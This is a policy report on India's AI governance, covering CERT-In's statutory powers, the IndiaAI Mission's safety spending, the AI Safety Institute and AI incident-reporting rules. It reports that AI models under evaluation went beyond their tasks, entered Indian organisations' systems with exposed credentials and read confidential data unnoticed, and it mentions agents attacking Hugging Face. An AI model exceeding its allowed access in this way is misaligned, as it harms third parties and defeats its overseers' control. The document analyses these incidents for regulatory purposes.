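# CERT-In's role in India's AI governance

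## CERT-In, the IndiaAI Mission and the AI Safety Institute

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is India's national agency for responding to cyber incidents such as malware outbreaks, data theft and attacks on networks. It is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for artificial intelligence. India has no general AI statute, so MeitY governs AI through older laws, non-binding guidelines and public spending. CERT-In is one of the bodies involved that has a legal power to compel compliance. Two newer MeitY initiatives, the IndiaAI Mission and the AI Safety Institute, deal explicitly with AI. The mission is a spending programme. The government announced the institute in January 2025 but had still not formally constituted it in October 2026.

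### CERT-In's powers under section 70B

CERT-In gets its authority from section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000. Sub-section (1) requires the central government to appoint the agency, which it did by a notification of 27 October 2009. Sub-section (4) lists the agency's functions, which CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) repeat. CERT-In collects, analyses and circulates information on cyber incidents, forecasts them and issues alerts, takes emergency measures, and coordinates the response. It also issues guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers on security practice and incident reporting. The government can add other cyber security functions by rule, as it did with security auditing in 2013.

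CERT-In's enforcement power comes from sub-section (6), which lets it demand information from, and give directions to, service providers, intermediaries (platforms and others that carry users' data), data centres, companies and "any other person". Under sub-section (7), as amended by the Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act 2023, anyone who withholds the information or disobeys a direction faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees (ten million), or both. CERT-In uses the power for general rules as well as single cases. Its April 2022 order, for example, gives organisations six hours to report a listed incident.

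That list of functions does not mention artificial intelligence, and MeitY holds that it does not need to. In written evidence to Parliament, printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the ministry argued that the Act is technology neutral and does not distinguish between computers that run AI and computers that do not. On that reading, CERT-In could demand logs from a chatbot's developer, or from the cloud firm that hosts it, just as it could from a bank. But every function in sub-section (4) concerns cyber incidents or cyber security, so section 70B gives CERT-In no obvious power to act if a lender's model rejects applicants because of their caste and nobody has tampered with the model.

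The Press Information Bureau's official profile, *CERT-In* (2026), reports that the agency handled more than 2.94 million cybersecurity incidents in 2025. That year it also issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, and ran 122 drills with about 1,570 organisations. It keeps a panel of 231 private and public auditing organisations rather than carrying out all the audits itself. Under its 2025 audit guidelines, which bind those auditors and the organisations the law covers, a full audit should take place at least once a year.

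The financial and power sectors have their own incident response teams. CSIRT-Fin, the Computer Security Incident Response Team for the financial sector, operates inside CERT-In and under its leadership. It coordinates the response to incidents at banks, insurers and other financial firms, and has also trialled an AI tool that authenticates customers by their behaviour. CSIRT-Power is less closely tied to CERT-In, and the Press Information Bureau calls it an "extended arm". It analyses incidents at power utilities, acts on threat intelligence from CERT-In, ensures that audits take place and fixes weaknesses reported by CERT-In's malware centre. The Ministry of Power told the Standing Committee that draft regulations would require utilities to report cyber incidents to CERT-In. Attacks on AI systems in banks or on the grid can therefore be reported to CERT-In through an existing channel, although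 it was not designed with AI in mind.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its safety pillar

The IndiaAI Mission has no comparable powers. It is a budget with a programme attached. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) to spend over five years on seven "pillars". MeitY gave the Standing Committee this breakdown:

| Pillar | What it pays for | ₹ crore |
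|---|---|---|
| Compute | A shared pool of 10,000 or more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian large multimodal models | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups at all stages | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and data labs in smaller cities | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI applications for set public problems | 689.05 |
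| Datasets Platform | Access to public-sector data | 199.55 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Responsible-AI projects, tools, checklists and governance frameworks | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

Safety gets about 0.2 per cent of the Mission's total, a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads. The compute pillar has far exceeded its first target. By February 2026 it had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the guidelines MeitY published in November 2025.

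The Safe and Trusted AI pillar invites proposals on set themes and funds the best. Its first call drew over 2,000 responses, from which the Mission chose eight projects. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur took on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur took on bias in health-care systems. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation. MeitY described only one result in its progress report on these projects to the Standing Committee. A team at IIT Roorkee had developed an initial method for balancing training data by class and by sensitive attributes.

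A second call opened on 10 December 2024, on themes including watermarking, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. It drew more than 400 proposals, and the Mission had picked five by October 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) reported.

### The AI Safety Institute from 2025 to late 2026

The institute grew out of this pillar. MeitY first consulted researchers, start-ups and think tanks on whether India should have a body to assess AI models and their risks, and the government announced one in January 2025. The text carried by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes an institute "incubated by IndiaAI Mission" on a hub-and-spoke model. A small centre would set the direction, and universities, research bodies and companies would join it and carry out projects under the pillar. The research was to be based on Indian datasets and suit India's languages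 and social conditions.

In May 2025 IndiaAI, the body that runs the Mission, invited institutions to become the spokes. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would divide tasks among the cells according to their expertise. Universities, research institutes, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could each submit one proposal. IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. The published mandate covered tools, benchmarks and measurement systems for AI risk, India-specific frameworks and protocols, training, and preparation for "next-generation AI systems". No list of the chosen partners has come to light, nor has the name of a director, a headcount or a budget separate from the pillar's ₹20.46 crore.

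Official descriptions of the institute over the following year are hard to reconcile. The May 2025 call described it as already "established". In February 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi called it a "dedicated mechanism" for the ethical, safe and responsible deployment of AI, as Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026) reported. In March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute had eight projects under way, not counting the five chosen the previous autumn. Yet in the Standing Committee report of the same month, MeitY's replies variously describe the institute as "launched", "being established" and something India "will establish". Timing probably explains part of the inconsistency, since the committee took evidence from January 2025 to January 2026 and printed the replies together.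 But "will establish" comes from the ministry's answer to a direct question about the institute's status.

The clearest official statement came on 7 October 2026 from Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY. Shrivastava told a conference in New Delhi that 13 projects were in place under the pillar and that more would follow after the "formal constitution" of the AI Safety Institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). This statement deserves more weight than the earlier descriptions because it is later and comes from the official who runs the programme incubating the institute. The total of 13 equals the eight projects from the first round plus the five from the second, so the portfolio had apparently not grown in a year.

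Six days before Shrivastava spoke, a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), called for an institute even though India had already announced one. It warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their answers. It defined such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. India did not have one by that standard. It had announced an institute, called for partners and awarded research grants, but no model evaluation or draft standard under the institute's name has come to light. At the same conference as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which holds one of the Mission's eight first-round projects, complained that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark.

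Officials did not dispute the need. Shrivastava called for proper regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attacks by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI platform. The wider policy has also been delayed. On 8 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that a consultation paper on AI regulation would be published within a month. By 6 December it had still not been published, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

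### How the two bodies compare

| | CERT-In | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 70B of the IT Act; appointed in 2009 | No statute; part of a Mission pillar |
| Powers | Can demand information and issue binding directions, with a criminal penalty for refusal | None to compel; research, tools, draft standards and advice |
| Staff | No headcount in its official profile | No headcount in IndiaAI's call for partners |
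| Money | An unstated share of ₹782 crore for cybersecurity in 2025–26 | An unstated share of ₹20.46 crore over five years |
| Subject | Cyber incidents, whether or not AI plays a part | Harm from AI, whether or not anyone breached a system |
| Output | Alerts, advisories, audits, drills and binding rules | 13 funded projects under the pillar |

The money row needs some care because neither figure is the body's own budget and one covers a single year. Even so, the government funds cybersecurity at about 190 times the level of AI safety (₹782 crore a year against roughly ₹4 crore).

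The difference in output is more surprising because CERT-In has published steadily on AI despite having no AI mandate. It issued an advisory on applications built on language models in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, then advisories on deepfakes in November 2024 and generative AI in March 2025. It launched a professional certificate in AI security with the security company SISA in September 2024, and the following month ran an exercise on AI-enabled attacks with the response teams of south-east Asian countries. It co-signed a French-led risk analysis of AI in February 2025 and issued technical guidelines in July 2025 on an "AI bill of materials", a list of what goes into an AI system.

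All of this is security work, though. In its advisories, CERT-In tells users how to protect themselves from a model's weaknesses or from criminals who use one. Finding out whether a model discriminates, or how capable it is of causing serious harm, takes different expertise, which the institute was meant to supply. CERT-In's record is a reason to take it seriously on AI security, but it is little evidence that the agency could do the institute's job.

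### Links between them

No agreement, joint project or shared committee between CERT-In and either the AI Safety Institute or the wider IndiaAI Mission has come to light. Their officials work in the same ministry and may well consult each other without leaving a public record, but sharing a minister is not evidence of joint work. CERT-In is also missing from several places where one would expect to find it.

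The call for partners does not mention CERT-In, although government agencies could apply and IndiaAI promised to engage ministries and departments. The Mission's cybersecurity hackathon is a stronger example of CERT-In's absence. The Mission launched the contest in October 2024 to build AI tools that help citizens report cybercrime, and chose as its partner the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, which belongs to the Ministry of Home Affairs. The choice makes sense given the focus on crime reporting, but it shows that the Mission could form a formal partnership with a cyber agency when it wanted one, and that it went outside its own ministry to do so.

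CERT-In and the IndiaAI Mission worked in parallel on deepfakes. CERT-In published its advisory on 27 November 2024, and less than two weeks later the Mission invited proposals for detection tools. In its replies to the Standing Committee on the risks of foreign AI models, MeitY likewise cited CERT-In's bill-of-materials guidelines and the Mission's spending on Indian models as separate measures. The Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, which dates from April 2024, may include both bodies, since its tasks include joint guidance and common inventories of AI risk. The ministry's reply describes those tasks but does not list the committee's members.

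The Press Information Bureau's official summary of the 2025 guidelines also treats CERT-In and the AI Safety Institute separately. It lists CERT-In among the existing means of mitigating risk and the institute among the institutions that need resources. It describes closer integration of technical expertise on AI safety as an improvement still to be made.

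## What the 2025 guidelines assign to CERT-In

The full text of the 2025 guidelines, released through the Press Information Bureau, mentions CERT-In in four places. The guidelines give the agency a supporting role in AI security but no new powers. They also call for a national database of AI harms but do not specify who should run it.

### From the January 2025 draft to the final text

The guidelines began with an advisory group on AI that the government set up in 2023 under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote a draft, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. The draft received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. In July MeitY appointed a drafting committee, again under Ravindran, to review them, and MeitY published the final text in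 November. The committee's eleven listed participants came from MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission, the telecoms department, the government think tank NITI Aayog, academia, a law firm and a software industry group, and none had a CERT-In affiliation.

In the January draft, the subcommittee proposed that MeitY create a Technical Secretariat to "establish, house, and operate" an incident database, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by a US–India business forum, describes a secretariat staffed by existing MeitY officials, outside recruits and young professionals. Reporting would at first have been compulsory for public bodies and voluntary for private ones, according to a newspaper report reposted by SFIT Library (2025).

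The final text has no Technical Secretariat, names no operator for the national database, and relies on encouragement for both public and private bodies. The committee did not explain these changes, which leave CERT-In, the AI Safety Institute and MeitY as possible hosts for the database.

### The judgement that India needs no separate AI law

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage" because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, it said that the IT Act and the criminal code cover impersonation by deepfake, the data protection act covers training on personal data without consent, and several equality and labour statutes cover discriminatory hiring tools. Its conclusion was conditional on regulators enforcing these laws promptly and consistently, and on the government urgently reviewing them for gaps.

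Without a new statute or an AI regulator, the government can compel AI companies only through bodies that already have legal powers. This made CERT-In's existing powers more important.

Officials have since moved away from the committee's view. In April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the new coordinating body would press for a unified legal framework. By July, S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who signed the guidelines' foreword, had said that India may need dedicated legislation, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the paper Vaishnaw promised on 8 October would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which would build legal requirements into the design of systems.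 On 23 October the minister went further, saying that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (EconoTimes, 2026). The consultation paper was still unpublished in early December, so the guidelines remain the fullest official account of which body does what, though that may change soon.

### The four passages on CERT-In

The most concrete assignment concerns incident reporting. The committee wanted the government to use existing mechanisms, "such as those operated by" CERT-In, to monitor vulnerabilities in AI systems across critical sectors. It also wanted these mechanisms to support the development of AI-driven detection tools, such as those that spot anomalies or deepfakes, to counter AI-enabled disinformation.

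Monitoring vulnerabilities is close to what CERT-In already does, since it collects incident reports and publishes vulnerability notes. But incident reports alone are a poor way to find weaknesses, because a flaw in a bank's fraud-detection model, for example, may cause no reportable incident until someone exploits it. The committee did not say how CERT-In would learn of such a flaw sooner. A power grid's AI system could also concern both CERT-In and the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC), which the Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary calls the nodal body for safeguarding critical information infrastructure. The committee did not divide the work between them.

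The detection tools are further from CERT-In's statutory functions, because section 70B is about cyber security and disinformation can spread without anyone attacking a computer. The committee may have meant only that developers could use CERT-In's data to build better detectors, which would not require a wider mandate.

The guidelines give MeitY the lead on regulation and expect it to provide guidance "in collaboration with bodies such as" the AI Safety Institute and CERT-In. CERT-In can already issue security guidelines under section 70B, so this adds only an expectation that the ministry will consult it on AI. That expectation is not strong, since the committee named only the AI Safety Institute as a possible author when it discussed guidance notes, model codes and circulars explaining how existing laws apply to AI.

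CERT-In also appears in a table of institutions, which the committee labelled illustrative. The table groups it under "government agencies" with nine other bodies, including the ministries of home affairs, external affairs, agriculture and education. All ten share one list of functions:

- governing AI in their own domains and issuing rules for them;
- enforcing the law, supervising compliance and handling grievances;
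- monitoring AI-driven disinformation, and "cybersecurity analysis and attribution";
- conducting India's diplomacy on AI governance.

The table assigns these functions to the row as a whole, so it does not make CERT-In responsible for each of them. CERT-In does not run India's diplomacy, for example. Of the bodies in the row, CERT-In is the best suited to cybersecurity analysis. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, could equally be a job for the Ministry of Home Affairs, which has its own cybercrime centre. NCIIPC does not appear in the table.

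The strongest statement about CERT-In is in an annexure on existing law. There the committee wrote that the 2022 Directions, with their six-hour reporting deadline, "directly cover" AI systems integrated into cloud platforms, financial technology or critical infrastructure. It added that organisations must keep logs for 180 days and enable audits. These duties come from CERT-In's own order and don't depend on the guidelines. The annexure still helps CERT-In, because a company that claims its AI model falls outside the Directions now has to argue against a document published by the agency's parent ministry.

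The annexure refers only to cybersecurity incidents. If a hospital's model misreads scans because it was trained on poor data, that is not a cybersecurity incident merely because the model runs in the cloud.

### How the AI incidents database would work

The committee proposed the database because India lacks evidence about the harm that AI actually causes. Policymakers would use it to learn which harms occur, when they occur and how AI contributes to them. The proposed system would work as follows:

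1. A company, public body, regulator or member of the public reports an incident. The system protects the reporter's confidentiality and does not threaten penalties.
2. A sectoral regulator or another authorised body keeps the report in a local database.
3. Each local database uses the same schema, meaning the same fields and categories, so that analysts can compare records from different sectors.
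4. A national system queries the local databases and collects data from them. This is what the committee meant by a "federated" design.
5. Analysts look for patterns, and policymakers use the results to identify new risks and revise India's framework for assessing and classifying them.

If a lender's model rejects applicants because of their caste, the case falls outside CERT-In's remit. The lender could report the problem to a database kept by the Reserve Bank of India, the banking regulator, and national analysts could then check whether insurers or recruiters had reported something similar.

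Bodies in two sectors had already outlined parts of this design. A Reserve Bank committee had proposed tiered reporting of AI failures, including bias and unintended outcomes. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body, had published a draft schema for an AI incident database covering telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

The committee's plans for security information bring the database closer to CERT-In's work. The committee wanted to add classified threat intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats", with secure channels and storage. It suggested that law enforcement agencies work with the AI Safety Institute and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), a proposed advisory body, to turn incident reports into risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. It did not include CERT-In in that group, although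 it had just proposed using CERT-In's reporting mechanisms to monitor such sectors. It also did not explain how one system could both take reports from the public and hold classified material, or how penalty-free reporting would fit with CERT-In's compulsory rules.

The guidelines also define an AI incident in two ways. The main text uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The glossary instead covers malfunctions, unintended results and erratic behaviour, including cases where harm or a breach of someone's legal rights was only a possibility. A fraudster who clones a voice with software that works as intended causes an incident under the OECD definition but probably not under the glossary's. The reverse is true of a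 malfunction that somebody catches before it hurts anyone. Whoever writes the common schema will have to choose between the definitions or combine them, and the choice will affect how many of CERT-In's cases belong in the database.

There is no public evidence of a working national database. The committee's action plan scheduled the groundwork for the short term and the launch for the medium term, but set no dates for either. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau still listed the database as a medium-term step.

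### What the guidelines left to other bodies

The committee gave CERT-In no general authority over AI. MeitY is the lead ministry, and sectoral regulators enforce the rules in their own fields. The AI Safety Institute, once formally constituted, is supposed to test AI systems and be the main body guiding their safe development. The committee assigned standards work to the Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, even though it listed cybersecurity among the subjects that need common standards. It also called for monitoring, audit trails and reporting protocols to prevent a loss of control over AI in critical sectors, but did not say who should receive the reports.

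The guidelines are non-binding, so they could not enlarge CERT-In's statutory powers. Giving CERT-In authority over biased or unsafe models that nobody has attacked would probably require an amendment to the Act rather than a new rule. The committee recommended amending the Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems and who is liable for them, but proposed no change to section 70B.

CERT-In did not get a named seat on the proposed AI Governance Group (AIGG) either, a small, permanent body meant to coordinate AI policy across ministries. MeitY set up the AIGG's equivalent, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), on 13 April 2026, along with the TPEC.

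| | Recommended in November 2025 | Set up in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | AIGG | AIGEG |
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecoms | MeitY, economic affairs, science and technology, telecoms |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser |
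| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, and sectoral bodies such as the Reserve Bank | None |
| National security | No separate seat | National Security Council Secretariat |
| TPEC | Experts in AI research, engineering, law, public administration and national security | MeitY secretary, two professors and three industry representatives |
| CERT-In | No named seat on either body | No named seat on either body |

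MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members. Three are from MeitY: the minister, the minister of state and the secretary, who convenes the group. This gives CERT-In's ministry more influence than it would have had under the Principal Scientific Adviser. Any of the three could raise an AI security problem on CERT-In's behalf, but the agency has to rely on them to do so. The government left out the Ministry of Home Affairs, so the representative of the National Security Council Secretariat is the only member whose post is specifically about security.

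The regulators' absence has attracted more attention. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, called it a "notable gap" that had raised questions about how comprehensive the new arrangement was. Their absence also makes the incidents database harder to organise, because the committee expected sectoral regulators to run many of the local databases, and they now have no seat on the body where ministries coordinate AI policy.

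The AIGEG's terms of reference repeat the functions the committee suggested for the AIGG, including studying emerging risks and gaps in regulation. MeitY added three economic tasks. The group is to draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and assess the effects on jobs. The terms do not mention cyber security, incident reporting or the database.

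The TPEC has six members, according to MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). The MeitY secretary chairs it. Ravindran is a member, as is Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three seats go to representatives of NASSCOM (the software industry's association), the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. The guidelines had called for national security expertise, including people from law enforcement, but none of the six seats is reserved for it. The Data Security Council, an industry body, is the most likely source of cyber security advice, and CERT-In, the national cyber agency, has no seat. MeitY's memorandum also leaves out the work on incident reports that the guidelines had suggested for the TPEC.

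## How CERT-In handles AI security incidents and sets security rules

CERT-In's binding rule on AI security incidents comes from the 2022 Directions, an order issued under section 70B on 28 April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Breaking the rule carries that section's criminal penalty. CERT-In published much more about AI in 2026, but those documents are advice or have an uncertain legal status, except where they repeat the Directions.

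### The reporting route

The Directions require service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies to report incidents, but reporting is optional for individuals. An annexure lists 20 types of incident, the last of which covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activities affecting systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

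That entry fits cases in which an AI system is the target, such as the theft of a model, tampering with its training data, or an outsider tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing account details. It fits less well when the attacker uses AI as a tool, because the target may be an ordinary database. Most of those attacks fall under other entries, such as unauthorised access to IT systems or data, data breaches, data leaks and phishing, which apply whether a person or a software agent was responsible. The list does not cover a model that simply gives bad answers, although a chatbot that shows one customer another's records has probably caused a data leak.

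CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) restate the rule that an organisation must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. If a bank discovers in March that someone copied its fraud-detection model in January, it has six hours from the discovery. CERT-In softened the rule in FAQs in May 2022. An organisation can send what it knows within six hours and add the rest later, and the deadline applies to the more serious incidents, including data breaches, large-scale intrusions and threats to human safety. But the FAQs are not a legal document, so a company that relies on them to delay a report is taking a risk.

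CERT-In can then order the organisation to act, supply information or give other help. It can set the deadline and format, and can require information in near real time. It can also demand logs, which organisations must keep for 180 days. The Directions refer to the logs of all information and communication systems but do not specify which AI records count, so a company could keep its server logs and discard the prompts that would show how someone had manipulated its model.

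AI incidents have no separate reporting channel. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) gives a "CERT-In AI Cyber Defence Center" as its contact, but directs incident reports to the agency's general mailbox. Under rules from 2013, CERT-In decides how much help to give based on the incident's severity and the agency's resources. Threats to physical safety come first, followed by severe incidents on public information infrastructure and then large-scale or frequent ones. With millions of incidents a year, the agency cannot examine each one closely. It also uses what it learns to warn other organisations, but under the 2013 rules it can identify those that reported or suffered an incident only with their written consent or a court order.

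### The October 2026 advisory

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In issued an advisory titled *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* and rated it critical. The advisory described attacks by AI agents, software that can plan work, issue commands and act on the internet over long periods. CERT-In had learned of the attacks through disclosures by AI companies, forensic analysis of suspicious activity and its own searches for intruders.

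Several of the disclosures concerned models that AI companies were researching and evaluating on the internet. These models went beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations, where they read business records that included personal data and confidential material. They got in with exposed credentials, and agents in separate operations found and used the same credential again. None of the organisations noticed the access. In every case, the AI company found it in an internal review and disclosed it.

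CERT-In also found criminals using open-source AI agents in a campaign to extract money from Indian organisations. The tools were security-testing frameworks that people keep repackaging and redeploying, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Several agents could work in parallel for hours or days. They cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Organisations that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

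All the recent agent-driven incidents that CERT-In had observed stemmed from conventional weaknesses, so ordinary security work, such as removing exposed credentials, would have prevented much of the harm. But there is now less time to respond. If an attack takes only a few hours, an organisation can meet the six-hour deadline and still report too late for CERT-In to help contain it.

The undetected intrusions expose another weakness in the reporting rule, because the six hours begin only when a victim learns of the incident. These victims noticed nothing, so they broke no deadline before somebody told them. Each then presumably had to report the incident, even if CERT-In already knew about it. Without the AI companies' disclosures, CERT-In would have had to find the intrusions itself. It has some means of doing so. According to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026),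 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament in July that CERT-In had deployed AI-driven systems to detect malicious domains.

Criminals continued to use agents. On 20 November CERT-In issued another critical advisory, which reported that AI-driven attack frameworks were being used to target businesses, technology providers, government organisations and research institutions. CERT-In had again found the frameworks through its own searches.

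### Whether a foreign AI company must report its own model

CERT-In called the AI companies' disclosures "voluntary". That could mean the companies had no duty to report, or only that they came forward without being asked. Indian law is unclear on whether a foreign company must report what its own model did to somebody else.

The wording of the Directions gives some support for such a duty. The Directions apply to companies that notice a listed incident, which includes unauthorised access, and do not require the company to be the victim. In its 2022 FAQs, CERT-In said that any entity that notices an incident affecting several parties must report it. It also said that the Directions cover companies that serve users in India, even if they have no office there. Section 75 of the IT Act extends the Act to offences and contraventions committed abroad if they involve a computer in India.

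The AI company would have several replies. Most of the Directions concern how an organisation runs its own systems, such as keeping logs and synchronising clocks, and nobody had breached the company's systems. It could add that it was conducting research abroad, not serving Indian users. Section 75 also supports the case against the company less than it seems to, because failing to send a report from California is a different act from entering a computer in Mumbai. Courts generally read criminal provisions narrowly, which would favour the company if the wording is ambiguous.

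On balance, the text supports a duty for companies with users in India, but no known court ruling or published CERT-In order addresses the point. If the duty exists, it is also unclear when it starts. The company might "notice" the incident when its systems first log the model's actions, or only when an employee reviews the logs and recognises an intrusion. The second reading is more natural, but it gives a company that reviews its logs slowly more time than one that reviews them promptly.

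Reporting may also expose a company to liability. Under section 43 of the Act, a person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission can be liable for compensation. Another open question is whether a company "accesses" a computer when its model does so against instructions, and a cautious lawyer might advise against volunteering the evidence.

Once CERT-In knows about an incident, it can demand information under section 70B whether or not anyone had a duty to report it, so it could order an AI company to hand over the model's logs. Enforcing that order against a company with no staff or assets in India would still be difficult. CERT-In could remove much of the doubt about the duty to report by amending the Directions to cover developers whose models enter other people's systems.

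### The legal force of the 2026 documents

CERT-In issued four general documents on AI security in 2026, alongside its advisories on particular threats. Their legal status compares with that of the Directions as follows:

| Document | Addressed to | Legal basis | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Directions | Service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies, government bodies | Section 70B(6) | Binding, with a criminal penalty |
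| Advisory, 26 April 2026 | Organisations facing AI-driven attacks | Fits the advisory function in section 70B(4) | Advice |
| Blueprint, 25 May 2026 | Organisations in all sectors | None cited; fits the guideline function in section 70B(4) | Recommendations |
| Supplier guidelines, 10 June 2026 | Hardware, software, cloud and service suppliers operating in India | None cited for the new measures; fits section 70B(4) | Recommendations |
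| AI audit guidelines, 4 November 2026 | Government and private organisations that use AI | None named, according to press coverage | Unclear |

The April advisory, *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*, and the May blueprint deal mainly with attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster. In the blueprint, CERT-In set a 12-hour target, "where feasible", for patching or shielding internet-facing and other vital systems when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in them. It called its deadlines "indicative" and encouraged organisations to adopt its recommendations according to their own risks.

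### AI bills of materials and the supplier guidelines

CERT-In also recommended AI bills of materials in the blueprint, having covered them in its technical guidelines of July 2025. An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as its models, datasets and software libraries, and where they came from. If researchers find malicious code in a widely used library, a hospital with such a list can check whether its diagnostic model depends on that library. Without one, the hospital has to ask the supplier, which may have to ask its own suppliers. The list does not show whether a component is safe, and it goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model.

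In its June guidelines, CERT-In advised suppliers to give bills of materials, including those for AI, to their Indian customers and to CERT-In, and to update them regularly. The guidelines cover manufacturers, software vendors, cloud providers and other technology companies operating in India, which would include a foreign company that sells access to an AI model there.

CERT-In asked these suppliers to test their products with AI tools as well as conventional methods, so that they find flaws before attackers do. They should tell CERT-In and affected customers immediately about any flaw rated high or critical, and should also report any active exploitation. CERT-In suggested shorter deadlines for patches when attackers could probably use AI to exploit the flaw. For ordinary IT systems they are:

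| Severity of the flaw | Exploitation with AI is likely | Other reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Emergency release | 5 days |
| High | 7 days | 15 days |
| Medium | 14 days | 30 days |

Suppliers of operational technology, which controls physical equipment such as turbines, get longer deadlines because a faulty patch could stop a plant. The deadline for a critical flaw that AI could help exploit is 7 to 15 days.

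These deadlines do not fully align with those in the blueprint. CERT-In expects an organisation to patch or mitigate a high-severity flaw within five days, but gives the supplier at least seven days to produce the patch. Until the patch is available, the organisation may therefore have to isolate the system, restrict access or switch off a feature, as the blueprint recommends when no patch exists.

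The June document sounds more binding than it is. Its headings include "Specific Obligations" and "Compliance Verification and Enforcement", but CERT-In describes the measures as "compliance guidelines / recommendations" and mostly writes that suppliers "should" take them. Under the enforcement heading, CERT-In and other Indian organisations may test products, request evidence and hire outside auditors, but the document sets no penalty. A customer can make the measures binding by writing them into a contract, and CERT-In can separately demand information under section 70B. The six-hour reporting rule is also compulsory, but only because it comes from the 2022 Directions.

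It is also unclear whether the guidelines would have required the disclosures described in October. Their notification measures cover flaws and incidents that affect a supplier's own products and the organisations that use them, but an evaluation model can enter the systems of an organisation that has never bought anything from the model's developer.

### The November audit guidelines

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines* of 4 November 2026 are CERT-In's broadest document on AI. Its July 2025 audit guidelines already covered audits of AI systems and AI bills of materials. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, an audit under the 2025 guidelines runs from planning and risk assessment through testing to repairs and a follow-up check. The 2026 guidelines add a way to decide how much scrutiny each AI system needs.

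Every AI system, whatever its sector, goes into one of four tiers: low, moderate, high or critical risk. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), the organisation considers:

- how severe a security incident would be;
- how much the model or agent decides on its own;
- how sensitive, extensive and exposed the data is;
- whether anyone could reverse the damage or recover the data.

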